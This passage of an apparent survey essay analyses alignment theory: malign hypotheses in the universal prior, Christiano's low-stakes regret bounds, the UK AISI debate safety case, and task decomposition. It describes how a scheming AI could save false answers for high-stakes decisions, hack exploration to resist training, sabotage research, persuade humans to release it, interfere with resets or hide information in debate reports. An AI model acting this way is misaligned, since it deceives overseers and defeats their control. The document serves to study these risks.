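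Wyeth's 2025 post revives the idea of reusing part of the malign model in the honest one. The other universe fills up with intelligent life, so intelligence can be described in few bits given that universe's physics. That description would help the honest hypothesis locate the engineer too, since it rules out dust clouds and stars. Wyeth concludes that ignoring lifeless places can't save malign hypotheses many more bits than it takes to specify the other universe's physics, so they don't drastically outweigh their rivals. The argument is informal, but if it is right, a gap of 10,000 bits from this source is unlikely.

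### Could the inhabitants carry it out?

The estimates so far assume that simulated reasoners can control the program's output. Cohen doubts this because the program's instructions for writing output have no effect on the simulated universe, so its inhabitants can't discover them by observation. In Cohen's example, a machine has 80 such instructions, each with three options. That leaves 3⁸⁰ possible combinations, and guessing the right one would carry a penalty of about 127 bits.

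Christiano answered that the honest program faces a worse version of the same difficulty. None of those simple output rules would read a particular camera on Earth, so an honest program needs many extra instructions to find it. The inhabitants can build something that is easy to find, such as a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter, and can send their predictions through many channels at once. Christiano conceded that the camera appears earlier in history and has fewer other interesting objects around it, but he thought these advantages were minor. Neither of them counted the bits for a realistic case, so the exchange doesn't settle even whether this difficulty favors the malign programs or the honest one.

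The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a different objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so reasoners inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could influence that prior, but they wouldn't know how to use their influence. They can only study people who use a practical substitute. Such a substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is very slow, so the reasoners inside it couldn't influence the substitute.

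A commenter replied that influence doesn't require an exact simulation. For example, an expert on a government panel can guess which signals of trustworthiness officials will look for without building a copy of the government. That seems right, but it leaves open how much weight a slow universe would have in a prior that anyone could actually compute.

### Changing the prior

If bridge rules give malign hypotheses their advantage, designers could choose a prior that makes bridge rules cheap for everyone. Kosoy sketched one in the 2021 discussion. It builds each hypothesis in four steps:

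1. Pick a program from the Solomonoff prior, to serve as the physics.
2. Pick a number n with probability proportional to n⁻¹⁻ᵅ, where α is close to zero, so that very large values are common.
3. Pick a random finite automaton with n states, to serve as the bridge rules. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one by one and changes state according to a fixed table.
4. Run the program's output through the automaton, and use the result as the prediction.

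The idea is that physics should be simple to describe, even if it takes a lot of computation, while bridge rules should be easy to compute, even if they take a long description. Since every hypothesis gets a large allowance for bridge rules, a malign hypothesis should gain nothing by needing shorter ones. Kosoy admitted that the new prior differs from the old one only by a constant factor, but pointed out that the malign advantage is "merely" a constant factor too.

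Christiano had considered something similar and had run into trouble with giant universes that carry out every possible computation. The physics of such a universe is very simple, and the bridge rules could then select whichever computation gives the right data. Kosoy replied that the automaton would make this much less probable. To select a program of length n, the random automaton must contain a particular machine with about n states. If the automaton has m states, the chance of this is roughly m⁻ⁿ, far below the program's probability of 2⁻ⁿ in the Solomonoff prior. For n = 100 and m = 1,000,000, the penalty is about 2,000 bits instead of 100.

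Christiano was still "kind of scared of this approach", because the universal prior has flaws other than bridge rules and an attacker needs only one that the designers have missed. Kosoy thought that most flaws would do little harm. If a prior gives too much weight to some kind of universe, it also gives too much weight to attackers from that kind of universe, who will tend to share the bias and aim at the wrong targets. Such a flaw affects ε and δ in much the same way, so their ratio hardly changes.

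Christiano preferred to make the predictor reason at least as well as any attacker inside its hypotheses, rather than correct the prior in advance. If the attackers realise that some decisions matter more than others, the predictor should also infer this and adjust its weights.

Kosoy later developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the universe itself rather than the predictor's observations, so they need no bridge rules. Kosoy said that malign hypotheses would remain but would lose their astronomical advantage. Christiano doubted that this was enough for a method that acts only when its hypotheses make confident predictions. Such a method would need the true hypothesis to be within about 30 bits of the malign ones. When tasks are split into steps, a much larger gap, such as 1,000 bits, might be tolerable if each deviation does little harm.

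Xu also discusses the speed prior, which penalises a program by roughly one bit each time its running time doubles. A malign program that takes 10³⁰ times as long as the honest one would get a penalty about 100 bits larger. But an honest program that simulates physics from the beginning is slow as well, and Demski sees no strong reason yet to think a penalty on running time helps. Xu further suggests letting precise historical data determine which version of the prior the predictor uses. Simulated reasoners would then have to reproduce that history before they knew whom to target, though some universes might have enough computing power to do so.

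### Working without an estimate

The gap has no single size, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) reviews results showing that a change of language alters program lengths, and the number of wrong predictions, only by a constant, but this constant can be larger than the gap. If it takes 1,000 bits to translate between two languages in either direction, switching from one to the other can change the gap by up to 2,000 bits. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that the predictions from different languages converge as data accumulate. This helps little here, because K is the number of errors that happen before they converge.

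Whether shorter programs deserve more weight is also unsettled. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) argues that the approach fails to meet its own computability requirements and questions whether it justifies preferring simple hypotheses.

A measurement would also need an upper limit on ε, which is hard to get because it requires showing that no short malign program exists, and there is no general method for that. A lower limit on δ is easier, because writing down an honest program shows that one of that length exists. Without an upper limit on ε, designers can only assume that the malign hypotheses might hold all the remaining weight, which brings back the much larger limit of log₂(1/δ). Koen Holtman, another participant in the 2021 discussion, doubted that anyone had made the question of bits tractable, and suspected that the answer would depend on how the hypotheses are encoded.

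It may be possible to make the ratio matter less. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in another review under Xu's post that enough data will remove malign hypotheses from any predictor whose outputs don't affect the world it predicts. Christiano replied that malign hypotheses could wait for important decisions whose right answer nobody ever learns. But he agreed that the problem would be unimportant if people could get feedback on every important decision in time to recover from a mistake.

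## When can a few bad answers be tolerated?

The second premise of the defence is that no single deviation can do more than a small amount of harm. The harm an answer does depends on what happens afterwards, especially on whether anyone has time to repair the damage. Christiano formally defines this idea in his 2021 essay on low stakes.

### Christiano's definition

Suppose an AI system receives inputs x[1] to x[T], one at a time, and responds with outputs y[1] to y[T]. The definition uses three quantities:

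- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and is aligned at every later step.
- ρ is the most that U[t] can differ between two outputs at the same step, so it caps what one decision can change.
- B is the latency, as before, counted up to the next retraining.

The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by at most O(ρB√T), where O means "up to a constant factor". Researchers call this shortfall regret. The bound is of little use unless ρB, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

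If the demonstrator's answers are good, an imitator can be called "aligned" when it answers as the demonstrator would. The cap ρ then replaces h, the harm from one deviation.

The words "at every later step" have a large effect on ρ. Suppose an imitator accepts a faulty weld on the footbridge. If a later load test would reveal the fault, the mistake costs only a new weld, perhaps $5,000. But if the imitator also reads the test results and falsely reports that the bridge passed, nothing it does later will save the bridge, so this second answer costs perhaps $20 million. So ρ is at least $20 million, even though either false answer would do little harm without the other. The cap has to hold in every situation the system can reach, including those created by its own earlier errors.

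### Why one-step losses are enough

Christiano's argument begins by splitting the total regret into a separate loss for each step. Let y\*[t] be the aligned output at step t. Then

U[t+1](y\*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t]),

because both sides describe the same course of events, in which the system gives its actual outputs up to step t and aligned ones from then on. The table applies this to three decisions, with invented values in millions of dollars:

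| Step | Value if aligned from this step on | Value after the actual output, if aligned from then on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| 2 | 97 | 97 | 0 |
| 3 | 97 | 92 | 5 |

The losses sum to 8, which is the difference between the 100 that an aligned system would have achieved and the 92 that this one did. The values in between cancel, so mathematicians call the sum telescoping. In general,

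total regret = the sum over all steps of U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]).

Reinforcement-learning researchers call a general form of this identity the performance difference lemma. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) uses it to analyse AI systems that write a program over several attempts.

The system can therefore do well overall by keeping each one-step loss low. Christiano assumes that people have a perfect objective, meaning they can compute U[t](y) exactly, and that they train the system on it as it works. The training uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters slightly to reduce its loss. For a latency of one step, a standard theorem then bounds the total regret by O(ρ√T). Christiano expects longer latencies to work in basically the same way.

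That theorem assumes that the aligned model used for comparison stays fixed and that the loss is convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and Christiano offers only an informal argument for that case. He argues that if gradient descent fails to find the best possible model, aligned and unaligned models are hurt alike, so the fair comparison is with the best aligned model that training can find. A commenter objected that people should compare the system with whatever they would use instead, which might be better than anything training can find.

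The perfect objective is also unrealistic, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. Christiano therefore settles for a system that does as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what people believe at the time.

### A cap on the number of deviations

The same sum gives a stronger result for an imitator with a fixed deviation limit. Christiano's essay doesn't consider this case, but the derivation is short. Whenever the imitator gives the demonstrator's answer, the loss at that step is zero. Each deviation adds at most ρ. If there are at most K deviations, then

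total regret ≤ ρ × K.

This result doesn't require convexity, but it does depend on the assumptions behind K, such as that the imitator's list includes a true hypothesis. Suppose ρ is $10,000, K is 100 and the latency is one step. Over a million steps, the √T guarantee allows a loss of about $10 million, ignoring the constant factor, while the fixed limit allows $1 million. Over 100 million steps, the √T guarantee allows about $100 million, while the fixed limit still allows $1 million.

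Latency weakens both guarantees. No system can lose more than ρT in T steps, so a target of ρB√T is no stricter than this maximum until T exceeds B², which takes a million steps when the latency is 1,000 answers. In the earlier example with the same latency, audits held the expected number of deviations to 110,000, which is lower than the number of steps only after 110,000 steps.

The telescoping sum also changes the third premise of the defence, that harms add up no worse than linearly. If ρ measures harm in Christiano's way, the losses always add up exactly, so the premise holds automatically. The difficulty is then that ρ may be large for a single answer. In the footbridge example, the two false answers cost $5,000 and $20 million.

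### Recovering from a mistake

Imitation learning researchers had found a similar condition a decade earlier. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task of T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. A learner trained only on situations the expert encounters may err in them with probability ε. One mistake can then lead to an unfamiliar situation, where the learner keeps making mistakes until the task ends, so its extra loss can grow like T²ε.

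The bound is tighter if ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. Suppose one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A telescoping sum like Christiano's then shows that the extra loss is at most uTε. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and u = 5, this bound is 5, while the T²ε bound is 1,000, the highest loss possible.

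To get a low error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues let the learner act, record what the expert would have done in each situation it reaches, and retrain it on all the data so far. Auditing an imitator's answers supplies the same kind of data. Their method outperformed earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

The number u corresponds to ρ. It is small only if the expert can recover quickly, and in the worst case it grows in proportion to T. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that some problems resemble a cliff, where nobody can recover after a single mistake.

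Judging an action by what the expert would do next can also mislead a learner that is much less skilled than the expert. In an example from *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), such a learner always heads for the shorter, narrow road, which the expert could drive safely but the learner might not. Christiano's U[t] makes the same optimistic assumption about later steps. A choice that seems to do little harm by this measure can lead to a situation where every further error does serious harm.

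### A subproblem, not a description of the world

Christiano's essay proposes low stakes as a subproblem to solve first, without claiming that the world is low-stakes. That would require, for example, that no AI systems anywhere could quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources. Solving the subproblem would be real progress, and researchers who got stuck on it would at least have something easier to work on than the whole problem.

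Low stakes don't guarantee safety, because the argument also needs a good objective. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. That world can still deteriorate one piece at a time if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing.

In the discussion under the essay, Christiano explained that low stakes should be a property of the problem people face, not of the method they use to solve it. He wrote, "If your algorithm introduces high stakes internally then that's your problem." Amplification creates many new internal decisions, and the next section discusses whether those are low-stakes.

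### The debate safety case

The fullest recent use of the definition is in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. It outlines how a developer might argue that a slightly superhuman AI system is safe to use for research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

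The system learns through debate. Two AI debaters argue about the answer to a question, narrowing their disagreement to one small point, and a model that simulates human judgement decides who wins. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. During deployment, online training keeps this share below a limit ε.
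4. With an error rate of at most ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The sketch is set in an AI company that automates its own research, including alignment research. One copy of the system advises the developers and cannot run code. Most of the sketch concerns another copy, which works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take a person 5 to 15 days, not counting the computing time for experiments. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

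Buhl and colleagues think this setting can tolerate some false results. Unless it escapes, the copy in the datacentre can affect the outside world only through what it sends out. Resets limit how many harmful actions it can coordinate. The questions also avoid value judgements, where human judges may be more biased. Buhl and colleagues also assume the system is not extremely superhuman.

Since nobody can tell where the judging fails, they treat every remaining error as though a competent adversary had chosen it. Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage a piece of research, for instance by faking data without anyone noticing. The developer has to show that the system will probably take fewer than Z bad actions in one run. If a run has 5,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, the expected number of bad actions is five, so Z must be well above five.

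Over 1,000 such runs, the system would take about 5,000 bad actions. The argument therefore works only if errors from different runs can't combine. Buhl and colleagues admit that the system might interfere with the resets. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

Online training is meant to stop the error rate from rising when the work differs from the training data, or when a system that behaved well in training starts to behave differently in use. The developers use debate to evaluate every answer and action, and they retrain the system at regular intervals. The final paper gets a more extensive check, in which another version of the model debates its soundness n times. The developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

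This argument would fail in a high-stakes setting, where even a few errors could be disastrous before retraining corrected them. To extend it, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the system could generate many candidate actions and apply something like online training to them before carrying any out. They also suggest that methods developed to support the first two claims might help with the others. For example, a technique for finding situations in which a model would behave badly could supply training data that resembles deployment. They think it plausible that human judges are less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones, but they are far from confident in any of these ideas.

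### Objections and later work

The sketch drew detailed criticism when UK AISI posted it online. One commenter expected the debaters, the simulated judge or all three together to persuade a human to let them out, which would undermine a case for low stakes that depends on a sealed datacentre. An author replied that the fourth claim was the weakest part of the sketch, and that the sketch should have put more emphasis on the danger that the set-up "just won't be upheld". The team had spent less time on this claim because it ultimately wanted to cover high-stakes settings.

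Another commenter focused on exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never point out a particular kind of flaw. The sketch requires evidence that this isn't happening. The commenter thought getting this evidence in the worst case would be almost as hard as alignment itself, because it means getting a model to reveal anything it knows that people could verify.

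Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that the behaviour is possible. They fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively, and the models then resisted reinforcement learning in biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on related ones. Current frontier models can also reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training. The experimenters taught the fine-tuned models to resist, so that result doesn't show how often resistance would arise by itself.

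Evidence on sabotage itself is more reassuring so far. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases. This is evidence about what these models tend to do, but it doesn't show how large Z is, which the fourth claim depends on.

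In debate, a dishonest debater can break a claim into so many hard pieces that the opponent knows there is a flaw but can't find it. The sketch relied on a then-unpublished protocol meant to prevent this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has since set it out. One debater divides the problem into smaller claims, and the other only assigns probabilities to them. The protocol requires the overall answer to be stable, meaning that small changes in those probabilities don't change it. Without stability, the protocol may be of little use, but an honest opponent can still defeat a false argument.

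Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who include three of the sketch's four authors, raise the most serious challenge to the choice of setting. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that automated alignment research could go catastrophically wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. A company will eventually combine many research results into one judgement about whether its next system is safe to deploy. In most fields, later research exposes earlier mistakes, but here an overoptimistic judgement could lead the company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

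In one example, ten papers each suggest that the next system is safe. The risk looks very low to someone who treats the papers as independent. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, the risk is much higher, even though each paper's conclusion is supported by its own evidence. A decision based on all ten is high-stakes even if each paper might be low-stakes on its own.

Other kinds of research may still be low-stakes. Anthropic describes automating work on alignment failures that have public benchmarks, and calls this comparatively safe because an objective test measures success, rather than fallible human judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on ten such failures and warns that its results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. The decision to deploy a new system depends on that harder kind of research.

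Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, identify a kind of harm that an error rate doesn't measure. In the protocol they study, a debater reports a probability in each round, and the judge rules against a disputed report only if it is off by more than a set margin. A debater can shift every report by less than the margin and still win, because the protocol doesn't count such shifts as errors. The shifts can carry information about something unrelated to the question, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opposing debater look for consistent discrepancies across a series of rounds.

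*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for mostly justifying a system after its developers have built it, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Buhl and colleagues themselves say that their argument is not strong with current techniques. Geoffrey Irving, one of the four co-authors, later wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that no single bet in the field is "all that likely to work".

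### A share of errors or a number of errors

The debate sketch limits the proportion of answers that are wrong, whereas the deviation limit K restricts their number. The difference shows up in a regret bound that Buhl and colleagues give in a footnote. With ε′ for the error rate that remains after training, it is

O(ρB√T + ρε′T).

The first term is Christiano's. The second grows in proportion to the number of steps, so for a long enough deployment it dominates.

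This matters a lot for a defence that splits tasks. Suppose a city divides a $100 million project into T equal steps and no step can lose more than its share, so ρ is $100 million divided by T. The table shows the largest total loss under each guarantee, with K = 100, an error rate of 0.1% and a latency of one step. The √T column ignores the constant factor.

| Steps T | Cap per step ρ | At most K deviations (ρK) | √T guarantee (ρ√T) | Fixed error rate (ρε′T) |
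|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 1 million | $100 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 million | $1 | $100 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

Finer splitting reduces the first two losses towards zero. It doesn't change the third, because the number of errors rises exactly as fast as the harm from each one falls. When the error rate stays the same however finely the task is split, a designer can reduce the loss only by lowering that rate or the value of the whole project.

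Neither kind of limit determines which answers are wrong. UK AISI notes in its research agenda that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, while the worst case for safety is an advanced system that chooses them strategically. With an error rate of 0.1%, such a system could answer 999 routine questions correctly and save its one false answer for the question that matters.

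Further training doesn't lower the proportion, because the judge misses some errors. If a false answer wins its debate, training rewards it, and the system can give a similar answer next time. A malign hypothesis can't keep producing errors this way, because it loses its weight when an audit catches it. But K doesn't count the demonstrator's own mistakes. If the engineer in the footbridge example wrongly accepts one weld in a thousand, a perfect imitator will keep making that mistake at the same rate.

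## Does splitting a task make each answer harmless?

Splitting a task makes each question smaller, but it doesn't always make each false answer less harmful, which the defence requires. Some copy of the imitator has to combine the small answers, and that copy's answer can matter as much as the whole task. Christiano's remark that high stakes inside an algorithm are the designer's own problem applies to this combining step.

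### Size and influence

An answer's influence is the most harm that anyone could add to the final result by changing that answer alone, while the other copies still respond as the demonstrator would to whatever they receive. The cap h in the defence is the largest influence of any answer in the tree. Work on amplification seems to have no standard measure of influence, so this definition and the calculations based on it are new here.

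Suppose a city wants to know what it will cost to repair 1,024 streetlamps. The question splits in two, each half splits in two again, and so on ten times, which makes 2,047 questions in all. The form for one lamp accepts only figures from $0 to $1,000, the form for a pair accepts up to $2,000, and so on upwards. If harm is the size of the error in the final budget, the influence of an answer depends on its level:

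| Level | Number of answers | Largest influence of each |
|---|---|---|
| Final total | 1 | $1,024,000 |
| One level down | 2 | $512,000 |
| Five levels down | 32 | $32,000 |
| Ten levels down (single lamps) | 1,024 | $1,000 |

A false figure for one lamp barely changes the budget, but the top answer is the whole output, so a false answer there makes the budget wrong. If the designers split each lamp into two parts, each bottom answer can do at most $500 of harm, but the answers higher up can do as much harm as before. However finely the designers split the lamps, 63 answers will still have an influence of $32,000 or more.

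Malign hypotheses would aim for the answers with high influence. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen noted that some steps are better moments to deviate because acting on a false prediction there affects the world more. Christiano argued that if there are a billion competent malign models and the designers can consult the human only a billion times, the designers will lose at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity to deviate. A designer should therefore ask how many answers have high influence and whether K is large enough to capture them.

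The streetlamp problem is easy to fix by having a calculator do the adding. Imitators then answer only the bottom questions, and 100 deviations can distort the budget by at most $100,000. Splitting each lamp into a thousand parts worth at most $1 each would reduce this to $100, so finer splitting does limit the harm in this case.

Few important questions come with a fixed rule for combining the answers to their parts. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a trained model took over most of the splitting and combining. How a question is split also affects the final answer. If the copy at the top of the footbridge tree never asks about materials, the city won't learn about the faulty welds, even if every answer further down is true.

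People could also answer the top five levels of the streetlamp tree themselves, which hold 31 questions. No imitator's answer would then have an influence above $32,000. Each further halving of that limit roughly doubles the number of questions people must answer. To keep 100 deviations below 1% of the total in a tree of ten million questions, people would need to answer the top 14 levels, or 16,383 questions, which is less than 0.2% of the tree. Answering so few is enough only if harms add up as they do in a budget.

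### The influence of each answer about the footbridge

The footbridge works differently, because the city approves the design only if load, material and cost are all in order. Suppose that approving a dangerous bridge costs $20 million and that rejecting a sound design costs $500,000 in needless redesign. The influence of an answer then depends on what is wrong with the bridge:

| What is really wrong | Single false answers that change the outcome | Influence of each |
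|---|---|---|
| Only the welds | The welds, the verdict on material, the final recommendation | $20 million |
| The welds and the deck | The final recommendation | $20 million |
| Nothing | Any of the thirteen | $500,000 |

If only the welds are faulty, the other ten answers have no influence, since the city would reject the bridge whatever they were. But the city can't know this in advance. Any question about load or material might decide whether the city loses $20 million, so the city has to treat all of them as high-stakes.

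Splitting can even make this worse. Suppose the city replaces the question about the welds with 200 questions, one for each weld. Each question is smaller, but if a single bad weld can bring the bridge down, a wrong answer to any one of them can cost $20 million. A malign hypothesis then has 200 opportunities to cause that loss instead of one.

### Which tasks divide into harmless steps

Splitting works best when the outputs stay separate. Suppose a shop has an imitator translate a million product descriptions, and the worst mistake in any of them costs $50 in refunds. No translation affects another, so the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. With 100 deviations, the shop loses at most $5,000. With the 110,000 expected in the earlier example of audits and latency, it could lose $5.5 million, which is much more but still limited.

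The cap has to cover the worst description, not the typical one. If one of the million descriptions is a leaflet that gives the dose of a medicine, a false translation could kill someone. Routine code fixes raise the same problem, because requests that may look equally dull can carry very different risks. A bad fix to a small standalone program may only annoy its users, but a bad fix to software that many systems share could let an attacker into all of them.

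Many tasks instead combine many parts into one output, such as a computer program, a building or a research report. An error can then add little harm because the output is already flawed, or it can cancel another error. In an online exchange about Christiano's research agenda, a critic gave the example of typing a program, where a wrong character matters if everything so far is correct but hardly matters if the program already contains a syntax error. In a budget, two errors in opposite directions cancel, although such errors would not serve a goal that malign hypotheses share.

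Errors can also multiply. Suppose the city estimates a bridge's yearly risk of collapse by multiplying four numbers, each from a different subquestion, and approves any bridge with an estimated risk of one in a million or less. For one bridge, the true risk is one in 1,000. If one number is ten times too low, the estimate falls to one in 10,000, and if two are, it falls to one in 100,000. The city rejects the bridge in both cases. If three numbers are ten times too low, the estimate falls to one in a million and the city approves the bridge.

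The hardest case is a single irreversible decision, such as releasing a dangerous AI system that nobody may be able to recall. Splitting the safety analysis into a million pieces still leaves one final recommendation on which the whole outcome depends. A person can make the final decision, but will rely on a few summaries, each of which may be almost as influential as the decision itself. Splitting helps only if the person can weigh many separate pieces of evidence and no small group of them can change the conclusion. The section "Can the final answer survive a fixed number of bad ones?" discusses ways to arrange this.

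### Harms that grow faster than their number

Influence measures the effect of one false answer among honest ones. Several false answers can do more harm than the sum of their separate influences, in which case the premise that harms add up no worse than linearly fails. Suppose workers repair every weld that the imitator rejects, and the footbridge stands unless at least 20 bad welds remain. If 30 welds are bad, one false approval does no harm, and neither do 19, but 20 make the bridge collapse, at a cost of $20 million.

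Under Christiano's cap ρ, the twentieth false answer accounts for the full $20 million, so the cap for a single answer is $20 million instead of zero. Whichever figure is used, 100 deviations are more than enough to destroy the bridge.

If the engineer's own answer arrives after every step, each group of malign hypotheses loses its weight as soon as it deviates. In a plan that takes 20 answers, the early groups would therefore have to give up their weight so that others could finish the plan. In the 2021 discussion, a commenter suggested that they might do so, since a malign model could prefer a takeover by another malign model to no takeover. Cohen thought few would, because a world that serves one model's goals probably contains little that another model values.

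Answering in batches removes this difficulty for malign hypotheses. With a latency of 1,000 answers, one malign hypothesis with enough weight can give all 20 false answers before anyone compares the first with the engineer's. It doesn't need other malign hypotheses to give some of the answers, and it loses its weight only once. A tree whose bottom questions all run in parallel is therefore especially exposed to harms that require several false answers.

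The critic of Christiano's research agenda made a broader version of this objection. Splitting a big task into small decisions can protect it from scattered random errors, but an AI system with bad models is more likely to make many correlated errors. Someone who uses AI to help prevent a nuclear war can't separate out "avoiding catastrophes" as a limited part of the job, because all the reasoning involves it. The critic also described copies of an AI system that must all meet at the same place. Whether one copy chooses well depends on what the others choose, so scoring each choice separately can't capture the goal.

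Christiano replied that one can usually judge a decision by the difference it makes with everything else held fixed. This can fail if, for example, a prize requires three right answers and the system currently gets none right. Getting one right then gains nothing, and training can get stuck. Christiano would leave such cases to the overseer, the person or system that scores the decisions, who could penalise a first mistake with a better-trained system in mind. He added that every decision-maker faces similar difficulties, so the objection matters only if some unaligned rival would handle them better. These replies explain how to train a system that performs well, but they do not limit the combined harm from several captured answers.

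Kosoy's objection is that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis, and it applies even when no hypothesis is malign. Suppose one benign hypothesis predicts that the engineer would close the old bridge and then remove its supports, and another predicts that the engineer would keep the bridge open and leave the supports alone. Either plan is safe, but an imitator that follows the first hypothesis about the supports and the second about the traffic would remove the supports while the bridge is open and kill people.

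In the same discussion, Kosoy proposed assuming instead that any dangerous strategy is complicated relative to the demonstrator. Even a program with full access to the demonstrator would then need many extra bits to describe the strategy, so an imitator would be unlikely to find it by chance.

There are about 2¹⁸⁰⁰ ways to choose 100 answers to reverse out of ten million yes-or-no answers, so given the demonstrator, about 1,800 extra bits are enough to describe anything that 100 captured answers can bring about. If every dangerous strategy needs clearly more than that, 100 captured answers can't produce one. But it takes only about 23 bits to pick out a single answer. If one false answer can get a dangerous bridge approved, that strategy is very simple, and Kosoy's assumption is false for this tree.

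Errors too small to count as clear deviations can also multiply. Christiano considered a guarantee that a catastrophe is at most 1 + ε times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator, and thought HCH might require ε to be as small as 1/N, where N is presumably the number of calls in the tree. If each of 2,047 calls raised the chance of a catastrophe by a factor of 1.01, together they could raise it by a factor of about 700 million. With a factor of 1 + 1/2,047 per call, the combined factor would be only about 2.7.

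Christiano expected the number of questions put to the human to grow at least as fast as 1/ε, so large trees would take a lot of human time. He wondered whether an imitator could avoid this by learning what the demonstrator would have said elsewhere in the tree. Cohen was a little sceptical that anything looser than 1/N would be enough. The problem is less serious if the demonstrator always answers the same question the same way. In that case, if the imitator sees every true answer, at most K calls can differ from the demonstrator's answers.

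Christiano warns in *low stakes alignment* that harm can also accumulate from answers that each have almost no effect. A strict limit of 100 deviations would rule out a plan that needs a thousand captured answers, but not the small shifts in probability that can add up without limit when the demonstrator is partly random.

### Ways to lower the influence of an answer

Designers can restrict what an answer may contain, for example to a yes or no. A page of text could hold a persuasive argument or a working computer program, and a copy higher in the tree might believe the argument or run the program. A yes or no is too short to hold either. Short answers protect the copies that read them, but they don't make a decision less important. A false "yes" to whether to approve the bridge still costs $20 million. Short answers also slow the work down, and some ideas may be hard to pass on in short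 messages.

A list of permitted answers limits how far wrong an answer can be, as the form for the streetlamps did. It also prevents people from reporting problems the designers didn't foresee. An engineer who finds that the riverbank is washing away can't say so on a form that has room only for the thickness of the steel. A malign model may also be able to do harm using only answers the demonstrator might give. In the 2021 discussion, Cohen suggested that a malign model with no chance of a successful deviation could still shift probability from one such answer to another that suits its goals better. Even if every answer on the list is acceptable, the choice among them could therefore serve the malign model.

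Another option is to accept only outputs that somebody can check. If a computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof, a false step does no harm beyond wasting time. Most checks are much less complete. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run it and see that it works, but it is much harder to verify that it does nothing else, such as changing the contents of the computer's memory in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals.

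Yudkowsky thinks that an exact imitation of a human would avoid this problem, because its outputs would have only the properties of the human's outputs. Christiano agrees but doesn't think perfect imitation is plausible. His plan is to have a smarter system oversee a weaker one with some insight into its thinking, and to search for situations where the weaker system would behave badly. He says both are hard problems. If designers solved them, they would have less need to split tasks, since they could recognise a captured answer directly.

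Making outputs reversible reduces harm without restricting the answers. The city could open the footbridge to small groups before it allows crowds, as long as it doesn't rely on the same imitator for evidence of a fault. But requiring reversibility rules out many useful actions, because no one can take back a published secret or undo surgery.

A delay before acting gives people time to audit. Suppose the city holds back each batch of 1,000 answers, audits a random 1%, and discards the batch if any audited answer is false. If the batch contains one captured answer, the audit has a 1% chance of catching it. The chance of catching at least one is 18% if there are 20 captured answers and 95% if there are 300. Raising the audit rate to 14% would increase the chance with 20 captured answers to about 95%. A delay helps most when harm requires many false answers, and hardly helps when one is enough.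 The delay also makes the system too slow for work such as stopping a cyberattack in progress.

### Do trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole?

The defence aims to keep nearly every answer in the tree faithful to a good human. Yudkowsky argues that this may not be enough, because a system can lack a property that all its parts have. His argument reverses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces answers that appear to come from a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese, since the person doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks that the room as a whole can understand Chinese, and that the person inside therefore can't express a taste in food when the room orders from a restaurant.

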